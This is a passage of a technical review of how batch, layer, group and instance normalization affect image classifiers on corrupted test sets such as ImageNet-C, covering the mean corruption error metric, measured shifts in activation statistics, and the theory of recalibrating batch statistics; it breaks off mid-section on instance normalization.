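# Batch, Layer and Group Normalization in Image Classifiers under Noise, Blur and Weather Corruptions

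## How the normalization layers work and how corruption accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label. Most such networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range. Batch normalization, the usual kind in convolutional networks, does this at test time with averages stored during training. Fog, sensor noise or blur moves the true averages away from the stored ones, and accuracy drops far below accuracy on clean pictures. Researchers have asked how much of the drop comes from the outdated averages, how much accuracy returns when the averages are recomputed on the test pictures, and whether a layer that stores no averages would work better. The answers depend on what each layer averages over and how the standard benchmarks count errors.

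### One formula, four sets of numbers

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each response is an activation, and the full map of one filter's responses is a channel. Networks process images in batches because hardware handles many images at once more efficiently than one at a time. A layer's output is a block of activations for B images, each with C channels of H × W positions.

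A normalization layer takes each activation x in the block and returns

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of some set of activations, and ε is a small constant that keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero. The network learns a scale γ and a shift β for each channel along with its other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), who introduced batch normalization, added these parameters because forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 can restrict what the network can represent. If γ equals the channel's standard deviation and β equals its mean, the layer returns its input, so training can undo the normalization wherever that helps.

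Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, showed that batch normalization (BN), layer normalization (LN), group normalization (GN) and instance normalization (IN) all follow the formula above and differ only in the set of values over which they compute μ and σ². The counts below are for a batch of 32 images in an early layer with 64 channels and 56 × 56 positions.

| Layer | Activations that share one mean and variance | Values per set | Number of sets |
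|---|---|---|---|
| BN | One channel, all images in the batch, all positions | 100,352 | 64 |
| LN (whole-image form) | One image, all channels, all positions | 200,704 | 32 |
| GN (32 groups) | One image, one group of channels, all positions | 6,272 | 1,024 |
| IN | One image, one channel, all positions | 3,136 | 2,048 |

GN is the same as LN when there is one group and the same as IN when each channel is its own group. Only BN computes its mean and variance across images, which causes all of its peculiar behavior under corruption.

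The name "layer normalization" covers more than one computation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, took one mean and one variance over all the units of a layer for a single input, with recurrent networks for text chiefly in mind. Convolutional layers add positions, and one can average over those or leave them separate. Wu and He averaged over them, so each picture has one mean per layer. A transformer works differently again. It cuts the picture into patches and carries each patch as a vector of C numbers, called a token, and its LN layers treat every token separately. In the notation of *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), token j of image i has mean

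$$\mu_{ij}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_k x_{ijk}$$

In *An Introduction to Transformers*, Turner (2023) prefers the term "token normalization" for per-position LN, because convolutional-network researchers use "LayerNorm" sometimes for the whole-image version and sometimes for the per-position one. If fog covers the top half of a photograph, whole-image LN pools foggy and clear positions into one mean, whereas a transformer's tokens from the clear half enter the first LN layer with the same statistics as they would without the fog. A result for "LN" in a convolutional network therefore does not carry over to a vision transformer without further evidence.

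Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, introduced IN for networks that repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork, because they wanted to discard the photograph's contrast. For a classifier, this can remove useful information. Ioffe and Szegedy had already objected to normalizing with statistics from a single example because it discards the absolute scale of the activations, which may carry information about what is in the picture.

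### The two modes of batch normalization

During training, BN computes μ and σ² from the current batch, and the learning algorithm differentiates through both. When Ioffe and Szegedy left out the differentiation in early experiments, the model diverged. Because BN uses batch statistics, an image's activations depend on the other images in its batch, which adds some noise to training and tends to reduce overfitting.

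At test time, the same dependence on the rest of the batch is undesirable, because a photograph of a dog should get the same label whether it is processed alone or with thirty-one photographs of boats. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend "only on the input, deterministically", and *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) gives the same reason. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, go further and argue that using batch statistics at test time is often not legitimate, because the model no longer makes independent predictions.

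So BN switches to stored values. The usual recipe is a moving average, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* documents the version that most researchers run. After each training batch the layer updates its stored mean by

$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

and does likewise for the variance. In evaluation mode it stops updating and normalizes every image with what it has. These are the frozen statistics. Since μ and σ are now constants, the whole layer collapses into a fixed straight-line function of x:

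$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right)$$

Wu and He concluded that a BN network does not normalize at test time. Its BN layers only scale and shift their inputs, using fixed coefficients fitted to the training images. LN, GN and IN work the same way in training and testing, computing new statistics for each image.

The moving average is inaccurate early in training. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with 8,192 images per step. After 30 of 100 passes through the data, its error on clean validation images was 52.8% with the moving average and 39.4% with statistics recomputed from the current model. By the end of training, the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%. A fully trained network therefore has accurate stored statistics for clean images, provided its training batches were not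 tiny, so a mismatch on corrupted images comes from the images themselves. Ioffe and Szegedy ended their paper by asking whether recomputing the means and variances might be enough to adapt a network to new kinds of data, which others later tested at length.

### One channel under corruption

A small calculation shows what the mismatch does. Take a channel whose stored mean is 1 and whose stored standard deviation is 2, and ignore ε. On clean images the channel really does have those statistics, so the normalized values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose that noise in the pictures excites this filter, and across the noisy images the channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 3. The frozen layer still subtracts 1 and divides by 2. Its output has mean

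$$\frac{3-1}{2}=1$$

and standard deviation

$$\frac{3}{2}=1.5$$

Training fitted the rest of the network to values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at this point. The scale and shift parameters are also constants, so they do not correct the mismatch. The channel leaves the layer with mean γ + β instead of β, and with 1.5 times its usual spread.

Many networks follow BN with a rectifier, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. If the activations are roughly bell-shaped, γ is 1 and β is 0, then half of them pass through on clean images, compared with about three quarters on the noisy images. Distortion in a single channel might do little harm, but a ResNet-50 has dozens of BN layers with many channels each, and every layer passes its distorted output to the next. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate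 shift adaptation* that once the activation statistics change, the normalized activations no longer have the zero mean and unit variance that all the later layers depend on.

The gap between (1, 2) and (3, 3) is this channel's statistics shift. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on unlabelled noisy images gives 3 and 3, and normalizing with these recalibrated statistics returns the output to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier may still predict the wrong label. For example, a blur may have erased the fine texture that the filter responds to, and rescaling cannot restore it. A channel's mean can also move for reasons unrelated to image quality, such as a test batch that contains only boats.

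Much of the literature calls this problem covariate shift. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, define it as a change in the inputs but not in the relation between input and label, as when a network trained on driving scenes in clear weather is used in fog or snow. Recalibration is a form of test-time adaptation, which means changing a trained model using unlabelled test images. The "internal covariate shift" in the title of Ioffe and Szegedy's paper is the drift in a layer's inputs during training as the weights of earlier layers change. Schneider and colleagues carefully distinguish this from covariate shift, and evidence about one should not be taken as evidence about the other.

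### Why group normalization exists

GN was designed for tasks where memory limits the batch size. Object detection and segmentation need high-resolution images, and a graphics processor may hold only one or two of them at a time, too few for BN to estimate a mean well. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on the roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and measured error on its 50,000 validation images. With 32 images per processor, error was 23.6% for BN, 24.1% for GN, 25.3% for LN and 28.4% for IN. With smaller batches, BN's error rose to 24.8% at eight images per processor, 27.3% at four and 34.7% at two, while GN's stayed between 24.0% and 24.2%.

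At normal batch sizes, GN's validation error is half a point higher than BN's, but its training error is lower. This seems to be because GN lacks the noise of random batches, which helps regularize BN. The number of groups hardly matters between 2 and 64, where the error ranged from 24.1% to 24.7%. Using a single group, which turns GN into whole-image LN, raised the error noticeably.

Wu and Johnson later found that poor training explains only a minor part of BN's failure with small batches. For networks trained with normalization over two images at a time, computing the stored statistics more carefully cut error by 3.5 percentage points, and using batch statistics at test time cut it by another 6.5, with no change to the weights. The networks were then less than three points worse than one trained with ordinary batches. Most of the failure therefore came from a mismatch between training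 and test statistics, and it occurred on clean images. Wu and He's original case for GN also rests on error rates from clean images, so it provides little evidence either way about noise, blur or weather.

### The corrupted test sets

For those, nearly everyone uses the test sets of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. To build ImageNet-C they took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of corruption by software, each at five severities. That makes 75 altered copies of every picture, or 3.75 million images in all. The corruptions fall into four families:

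- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern. All the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. Researchers can use four additional corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. They should not train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

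CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. Averages on CIFAR-10-C may not be comparable between papers. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) includes the four extra types, for a total of 19 corruptions, while *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the standard 15. *Larger is not Better* also lists brightness as a digital corruption, so "weather" averages may cover different corruptions in different papers.

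Under the standard protocol, the network classifies each image without using information from the others. Recalibration deliberately uses the other images, which is easy because the benchmark groups them into large, uniform blocks, one for each corruption at each severity. Images from real cameras are less uniform. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic corruptions cannot cover all outdoor conditions, and they describe newer datasets intended to close the gap. ImageNet-3DCC uses the geometry of the scene so that fog or defocus depends on distance, while Continuously Changing Corruptions combines corruptions in pairs and varies their severity.

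### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for this by dividing by the errors of a fixed reference network. They chose AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that has no BN. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

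and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, which most papers print as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, lower is better, and a weak network can score above 100.

An mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, though it is easily mistaken for a plain error rate. ResNet-50 with frozen BN has an mCE of 76.7, but Schneider and colleagues report an average accuracy of 39.2% on the same images, which is an error rate of 60.8%. AlexNet's error, averaged over severities, is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so ResNet-50's corruption errors of 57 and 83 on these two correspond to plain error rates of about 32% and 77%.

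Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives mistakes on some corruptions more weight than others. One percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.77 points to that corruption's score, whereas one point on impulse noise adds 1.08. Two networks, A and B, might perform alike on 13 corruptions, while A has 10 points less error on brightness and B has 12 points less on impulse noise. B would then have the higher average accuracy, by about 0.13 points, but A would have the better mCE, by about 0.31. Such reversals happen only when the networks' overall scores are close. Schneider and colleagues report 52.6% accuracy both for a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial noise and stylized images and for one trained with DeepAugment, a data augmentation method, but their mCEs are 60.7 and 60.4. A difference of a few tenths in mCE is thus weak evidence that one normalization layer beats another, but the weighting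 does not explain a difference of ten points.

Accuracy on clean images can disagree with mCE by much more. DenseNet-121, a network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier ones, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%) and still has the better mCE, 73.4 against 76.7. To separate robustness from general skill, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every term before dividing:

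$$\text{Relative } CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

On this scale ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, because its higher accuracy on clean pictures gives it more accuracy to lose. A network that guesses at random on clean pictures would lose nothing under corruption and score close to zero, so this measure is best read alongside the other figures.

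Hendrycks and Dietterich's results include one pair of networks that differ in normalization, VGG-19 with BN and VGG-19 with no normalization. Adding BN lowered the clean error from 27.6% to 25.8%, the mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 and the relative mCE from 122.9 to 111.1, and the corruption error fell on all 15 corruptions. BN improved these results even though its frozen statistics did not match the corrupted images. The comparison covers only one architecture, but it suggests that the benefit of training with BN outweighed any harm from the outdated averages.

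## Measurements of what corruption does to activation statistics

Researchers measure how far corruption moves activation statistics by running clean and corrupted images through a trained batch normalization (BN) network and comparing the mean and variance of each channel. They can then check whether the network makes more mistakes when the statistics move further.

### Distance between clean and corrupted statistics

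Schneider and colleagues measured the BN statistics of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on all 50,000 validation images under the 15 standard corruptions and the four extra ones, each at five severities, for a total of 95 conditions. They worked from the front of the network to the back and corrected each layer's statistics before measuring later layers, so any shift they found in a late layer is more than distortion passed on by mismatched earlier layers.

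To compare two sets of statistics they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. They treated each channel as bell-shaped and unrelated to the other channels, and they divided by the clean standard deviation so that channels with large values would not dominate. For a channel with mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ on clean images, and μₜ and σₜ on corrupted ones, the squared distance is

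$$\widetilde W^2=\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2$$

The example channel, which went from mean 1 and standard deviation 2 to 3 and 3, has a squared distance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its distance is about 1.12. Summing the squared distances over each layer's channels and then averaging over layers gives one number for each corruption and severity. This number means little by itself but is useful for comparisons.

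The distance correlates with top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and the relation is nearly linear within a corruption family. Schneider and colleagues fitted one line per family, using only the five severities of an extra corruption (speckle noise for noise, Gaussian blur for blur, spatter for weather, saturation for digital). They then predicted the error on the family's standard corruptions from the distance alone. The mean distances in the table below are calculated from the published lines and predictions.

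| Family | Mean distance | Points of error per unit of distance | Predicted error | Actual error | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.76 | 24.7 | 69.7% | 73.3% | 5.8 |
| Blur | 1.47 | 37.6 | 54.5% | 64.9% | 11.0 |
| Weather | 1.42 | 25.8 | 42.9% | 53.9% | 11.2 |
| Digital | 1.22 | 37.2 | 52.0% | 54.4% | 7.0 |

Schneider and colleagues report that these lines are off by about 1 to 2 points for the corruption used in the fit and about 5 to 15 points for other corruptions in the same family. The first figure is a little low, since the line for spatter missed the five data points it was fitted to by an average of 5.5 points. The predictions were too low in all four families, so results for a new corruption tend to fall above the line rather than scatter around it.

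The line for one family of corruptions does not hold for another. At the average distance for noise, the blur line predicts an error of about 103%, which is impossible. Blur and weather move the statistics by nearly the same amount, yet blur causes 11 points more error. The distance the statistics move is therefore of limited use unless the type of corruption is also known.

Noise moves the statistics about twice as far as any other corruption family. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) found that recalibration on CIFAR-10-C helps most for noise and least for weather. Schneider and colleagues plotted the conditions so that those with similar statistics lay close together. Noise, blur and weather each formed a group, while the digital corruptions were spread out. They suggest that the similarity among noise types is why training on Gaussian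 noise also protects a network against other kinds of noise.

### Activations outside the training range

A network can fail because its layers receive values that did not occur in training. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), Nado, Padhy and colleagues looked for this in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the output of each BN layer just before the rectifier, averaged it over positions, and compared the spread of values on training images and on CIFAR-10-C. With frozen statistics, many channels produced values on corrupted images that were outside the training range, but with recalibrated statistics the two ranges largely coincided.

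For a single number they turned to the last hidden layer, whose activations h feed the final classification step. They fitted one multivariate normal distribution, p̂, to the activations on training images and another, q̂, to those on corrupted test images. They then averaged over the T test images:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\hat q(h_i)}{\hat p(h_i)}$$

This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution. It becomes very large when test activations fall where p̂ is almost zero, which makes it a good detector of values outside the training range. For a single channel it has a closed form:

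$$\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}-\frac12$$

The example channel scores 0.72. Swapping the clean and noisy images would lower the score to 0.35, because the narrow clean distribution fits inside the wide noisy one.

Nado and colleagues compared the divergence with the Brier score, the squared distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). Confident mistakes raise this score sharply. Across the 95 conditions, the Brier score worsened and accuracy fell roughly linearly as divergence increased. With frozen statistics, the network also produced many final scores of unusually large magnitude, which fits its tendency toward overconfidence on corrupted images.

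Nado and colleagues included versions of the network with other normalization layers in the same comparison, and found that only recalibrated BN brought the last hidden layer's activations close to their training distribution. In networks that normalize each image separately, corruption still shifted these activations away from those the final layer was trained on. Outdated averages are therefore one way corruption can disturb a network's later layers, but removing them from the design does not prevent the disturbance.

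Recalibrated BN still left a mismatch between activations on corrupted images and those from training. BN sets the mean and variance of each channel but not how channels vary together. Two channels that rise and fall together on clean images might do so less on noisy ones, even if both still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nado and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of its main directions. Recalibration brought the eigenvalues closer to those from training but did not make them equal, which may be why the network remained less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones. The remaining mismatch could be larger than this comparison suggests, because eigenvalues don't show whether the directions themselves changed.

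### Which layers shift most

Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts in the first and last downsampling layers of their ResNet-50, where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. The pattern also held when they used a symmetric version of the KL divergence instead of the normalized Wasserstein distance. They propose that shifts in the early layers reflect superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, while shifts in the late layers reflect changes that simple corrections near the input cannot undo.

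In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the single-channel KL formula to every BN layer of a ResNet-50 and combined the channels into a score that gives extra weight to layers where a few channels shift strongly. Intermediate layers scored high, while early and late layers scored low. Scores were higher throughout on ImageNet-C than on the easier CIFAR sets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and contours that survive corruption, whereas the middle layers are still turning these into object features and are easier to disturb.

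The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues used 50,000 images with one corruption at a time and fully corrected the earlier layers as they went. Jiang and colleagues used the first ten batches of 64 images, designed their method for batches that mix corruptions, and kept a large share of the stored statistics in every layer while measuring. Nobody appears to have varied these choices one at a time, so claims about where a ResNet-50's activation statistics shift most are best reported with the procedure used to measure them.

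The size of a shift in a layer's statistics also doesn't show how much the shift affects accuracy. Benz and colleagues divided eight CIFAR-10 networks into thirds and recalibrated one third at a time. Recalibrating the front third gave the best accuracy in seven of the eight networks. For ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.0% with frozen statistics, 83.7% after recalibrating the front third, 75.6% after the middle third and 74.5% after the last. *SITA* (2021) similarly found that, in a ResNet-26 with statistics estimated from augmented copies of a single test image, updating only the first block worked better than updating every block except the first.

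A likely reason is that an early mismatch distorts everything after it. When Nado and colleagues recalibrated only the last BN layer, their network did worse than when all its statistics were frozen. However, a network they trained with only one BN layer, placed before the final classification step, kept most of the benefit of recalibration. A late correction can evidently work if the network has been trained to depend on it.

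*TTN* (Lim, Kim et al., 2023) uses the classification task to measure how sensitive each channel is. For a clean training image and an altered copy, it compares the directions of the classification loss gradients with respect to the channel's scale and shift parameters. The channel counts as sensitive if the directions disagree, regardless of how far its mean has moved. The method then uses test statistics mainly in the sensitive channels and stored statistics elsewhere.

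### Style and content

Recalibration makes sense only if a channel's mean and variance reflect the corruption more than the objects in the pictures. Benz and colleagues describe this in terms of style transfer, where changing the means and variances inside an image generator changes the style of its pictures. In this interpretation, the statistics represent style (texture, contrast, graininess), and the pattern that remains after normalization represents content. Fog or noise would then be a change of style, which a network could remove by using the right statistics.

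Batch statistics were compared in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, with results averaged over 100 measurements. Two batches of different clean images had nearly the same means and variances, and so did two batches of different noisy images. The difference was clearly larger between a clean batch and a noisy batch, even when both contained the same pictures. A second test compared the network's features for clean and noisy versions of an image by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity fell as the noise became more severe, and recalibration raised it at every severity.

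*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) had already found much the same for whole datasets. A linear classifier could distinguish batches of Caltech-256 photographs from batches of Bing image search photographs almost perfectly by their BN statistics. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also fits the style interpretation. It reports that for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, adapting normalization layers works much better for corruptions than for more natural changes in the images.

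Differences in BN statistics can also come from the network's scale and shift parameters. Some networks have separate BN layers for clean images and for adversarial ones, which contain small changes computed to cause mistakes. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) showed that the gap between the two layers' statistics came largely from their different scale and shift parameters, though researchers had attributed it to the images. With the same parameters, clean and adversarial images had similar statistics. Schneider's and Benz's measurements avoid this problem because they pass clean and corrupted images through one network with one set of parameters.

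The evidence from Benz and colleagues covers only Gaussian noise in a single layer, and their batches of "different content" were random draws from the same 1,000 classes. Content largely averages out in such batches, so the test could hardly have detected its effect on the statistics. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) varied the mix of classes and found that recalibration does harm when only a few classes are present. Freezing the last 16 of a network's 37 BN layers prevented most of the harm, while freezing early layers did not help. The statistics of late layers therefore depend on which objects are in the batch.

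Jiang and colleagues measured the change with depth in more detail. They fed their network batches containing 15 corruptions and ten classes, then grouped the images in each layer by the similarity of their channel means. They found slightly more than 15 groups in the first few layers, almost exactly 15 in layers 6 to 40, and about ten in the deepest layers. This suggests that the images cluster by corruption through most of the network and by object near the end, although matching counts do not prove that the groups corresponded to corruptions and classes. "Style" seems to describe the statistics well in the early and middle layers but poorly in the last layers.

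### Whether the shift causes the errors

The correlations above would appear even if the shift were harmless. More severe noise moves the statistics further and also hides more of the object, so the shift and the error would both grow. A linear trend across five severities of one corruption is therefore especially weak evidence that the shift causes the error.

Schneider and colleagues' own figures imply that part of the correlation between distance and error comes from other damage that grows along with the shift in statistics. For Gaussian blur, the distance between clean and corrupted statistics tracks the error to within about three points. Yet recalibration, which removes the shift in means and variances, lowered the average error only from 58.1% to 57.4%, compared with a drop from 64.5% to 51.2% for speckle noise. The distance also continued to predict the error in all four families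 after recalibration, when the network no longer used the clean statistics.

They also ran the comparison in reverse, giving the network clean images but normalizing them with statistics measured on corrupted ones. This is closer to a causal test because the images were intact, so any additional errors had to come from the mismatch. With statistics from the noise corruptions, the error on clean images averaged 93.6%, compared with about 24% normally. The average was 57.1% with statistics from blur, 46.2% from digital corruptions and 43.7% from weather. A mismatch of this size can therefore ruin a network's predictions. The test does not measure how much of the error on real noisy images comes from the mismatch, since normalizing clean activations with noisy statistics distorts them in the opposite direction.

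Part of the remaining damage may be that images become more alike inside the network. Jiang and colleagues found that as severity rises on ImageNet-C, the deep-layer statistics of individual images move closer to their batch average. This leaves the network less information for telling classes apart, and shifting or rescaling whole channels cannot restore the differences. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) argues more generally that matching overall means and variances ignores shifts that differ between classes. If fog raised a channel's value for dogs and lowered it equally for boats, the channel's mean would stay the same, and the distance would miss much of the effect.

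BN may also make a network fragile for reasons other than its stored averages. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared networks with BN to matched ones without it on small grayscale images of digits and clothing. The BN networks often stayed accurate under weak noise, then lost accuracy abruptly beyond a certain noise strength, while the others declined more gradually. Changes that stayed within the images' typical patterns reduced accuracy less than random pixel noise or offsets to whole rows and columns. The paper attributes the abrupt drop to how normalized networks respond to input directions that the images do not occupy. Such noise would probably shift the BN statistics as well, so accuracy curves alone cannot separate the two explanations.

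## Theory of when correcting means and variances helps

Recalibration corrects only the mean and variance of each channel, so it can fully undo a corruption only if the corruption does no more than shift and scale each channel. Burns and Steinhardt state this condition in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*. Real corruptions meet it only roughly, and LN, GN and IN cancel a different set of changes than recalibration does.

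### The exact case

Suppose a corruption turns every activation x of a channel into

$$x' = ax+b$$

where a is positive and both a and b are the same for all images and all positions. If the clean channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrupted one has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Leaving out ε, recalibrated BN returns

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

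which is the clean value. The later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from clean pictures. Each channel can have its own a and b, because BN treats channels separately. A negative a would leave the sign flipped, since a standard deviation is never negative.

Dimming is a simple example. If a camera fault multiplies every pixel by 0.8 and adds a constant, and no pixel reaches pure black or white, then each filter in the first layer outputs 0.8 times its old value plus a constant that depends on the filter. The first BN layer removes this change once it has the new statistics, except near the image border, where networks usually pad with zeros.

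A channel's mean and variance are not enough to tell whether the condition holds. The earlier example channel went from mean 1 and standard deviation 2 to mean 3 and standard deviation 3, which fits a = 1.5 and b = 1.5. It also fits a corruption that adds independent noise with mean 2 and variance 5 to each activation, since 4 + 5 = 9. Recalibration gives mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both cases. With the added noise, though, five ninths of the output's variance is noise, and the output's correlation with the clean values is only two thirds.

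The requirement that a and b be shared is just as important. Burns and Steinhardt built cases where images or positions shift by different amounts, and recalibration can do harm in those cases.

### Why real corruptions may come close

Burns and Steinhardt also offer an intuition for why much of corruption's effect might be a change in scale and mean. They treat each filter as a detector that responds most strongly to one pattern.

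If the pattern a channel detects becomes more common in every image, the channel's mean rises. In their example, green is evidence of a frog, and then all the images turn greener. A somewhat green image is now ordinary and should no longer count as evidence, but a very green one still should. Subtracting the new mean has this effect.

Blur shrinks the variance of a channel that detects edges, because soft edges give outputs closer to zero. Training fitted the next layer to a wider range of inputs, and dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation stretches the remaining signal back to that range. This works well if blur weakens all edges by about the same factor. If it removes thin edges but leaves broad ones, no single scale factor a fits both, which may be why recalibration barely helped with Gaussian blur in Schneider and colleagues' measurements.

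According to this account, recalibration should help most when texture and other local image statistics change, and do little when the change is more abstract. In Burns and Steinhardt's tests, recalibration raised accuracy on ImageNet-C and slightly lowered it on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. These results fit the account, but it is an intuition and can't predict how large a gain will be.

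More general theory does little to explain when the correction helps. Researchers often justify matching feature distributions with a bound that guarantees good test accuracy if no classifier of the chosen type can tell the training features from the test features, and some classifier of that type does well on both. Burns and Steinhardt argue that such bounds are probably too loose to be informative for real networks.

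### Changes that do not follow a straight line

A corruption might change a channel's values nonlinearly, for instance by stretching high activations more than low ones. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) compares two corrections for this. One matches the mean and variance, as recalibrated BN does. The other matches quantiles, mapping the lowest test value to the lowest training value, the median to the median, and so on.

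If a corruption changes a channel's three equally common values from −1, 0 and 1 to −1, 0 and 3, matching the clean mean and variance gives −0.80, −0.32 and 1.12. Matching the clean quantiles recovers −1, 0 and 1 because the corruption kept the values in order. Mehrbod and colleagues prove that quantile matching recovers the clean values for any strictly increasing distortion, whereas mean and variance matching does so only for straight-line ones.

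The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, exact knowledge of both distributions, and a strictly increasing activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that each unit's corrupted value depends only on that unit's clean value. Random noise violates this last assumption, and quantile matching then restores the channel's distribution but not the individual values.

Quantile matching is more flexible than recalibrating means and variances, but it improved a BN ResNet-50 only slightly more. On ImageNet-C at severity 3, average accuracy was 54.4% with quantile matching and 53.1% with recalibrated statistics, though quantile matching did worse on defocus and Gaussian blur. Either most of the correctable change is close to linear, or 128 images are too few to estimate a hundred quantiles well.

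### What LN, GN and IN cancel

LN, GN and IN need no recalibration. A small example with one image, two channels, A and B, and two positions shows which changes they remove. LN here normalizes over the whole image.

| Image | Channel A | Channel B | IN output, A and B | LN output, A | LN output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 2 | 4, 6 | −1, 1 in both | −1.34, −0.45 | 0.45, 1.34 |
| Everything halved | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, 1 in both | −1.34, −0.45 | 0.45, 1.34 |
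| 2 added to A only | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | −1, 1 in both | −1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41 |

GN matches LN here if A and B share a group, and IN otherwise.

Halving has no effect because the mean and standard deviation of any set of activations halve along with the activations. With ε included, the output is

$$\frac{x/2-\mu/2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/4+\epsilon}}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+4\epsilon}}$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, this differs from the clean output by about 0.0015%. The difference matters only when the activations in a set are nearly constant.

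If a corruption adds 2 to channel A and leaves channel B unchanged, the mean that LN takes over both channels rises by 1. After LN subtracts this mean, but before it divides, A is 1 too high and B is 1 too low. The spread also changes because the two channels are now closer together. In general, if a corruption adds c to one of K channels that share statistics, the shared mean rises by c/K, and the affected channel keeps a shift of c − c/K. In a layer of 64 channels, GN with 32 groups has two channels per group and cancels half of the shift. In a layer of 2,048 channels, each group has 64 channels and GN cancels less than 2%.

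Recalibrated BN removes the addition, as IN does, if the same 2 is added to every image, and it removes the halving if every image is halved. LN, GN and IN still cancel a scale factor that differs between images, but recalibrated BN does not. A transformer's LN also cancels a separate scale factor for each token, but it leaves a shift in one channel almost unchanged because it averages over all the token's channels.

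Corruption probably causes both kinds of change. Lower contrast weakens the responses of most filters together, while pixel noise strengthens the responses of filters for fine detail much more than those of filters for broad color. This helps explain why Nado and colleagues still found shifted activations in the last hidden layer of networks that normalize each image separately.

### What instance normalization discards

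IN cancels the most in the two-channel example, so it might seem the best choice. Labatie, Masters and colleagues (2021), in *Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence*, worked out the cost. For one channel after normalization, let m be the mean over the positions of a single image and s the standard deviation over those positions. The channel's average squared value then splits into four parts, with E and Var taken over images:

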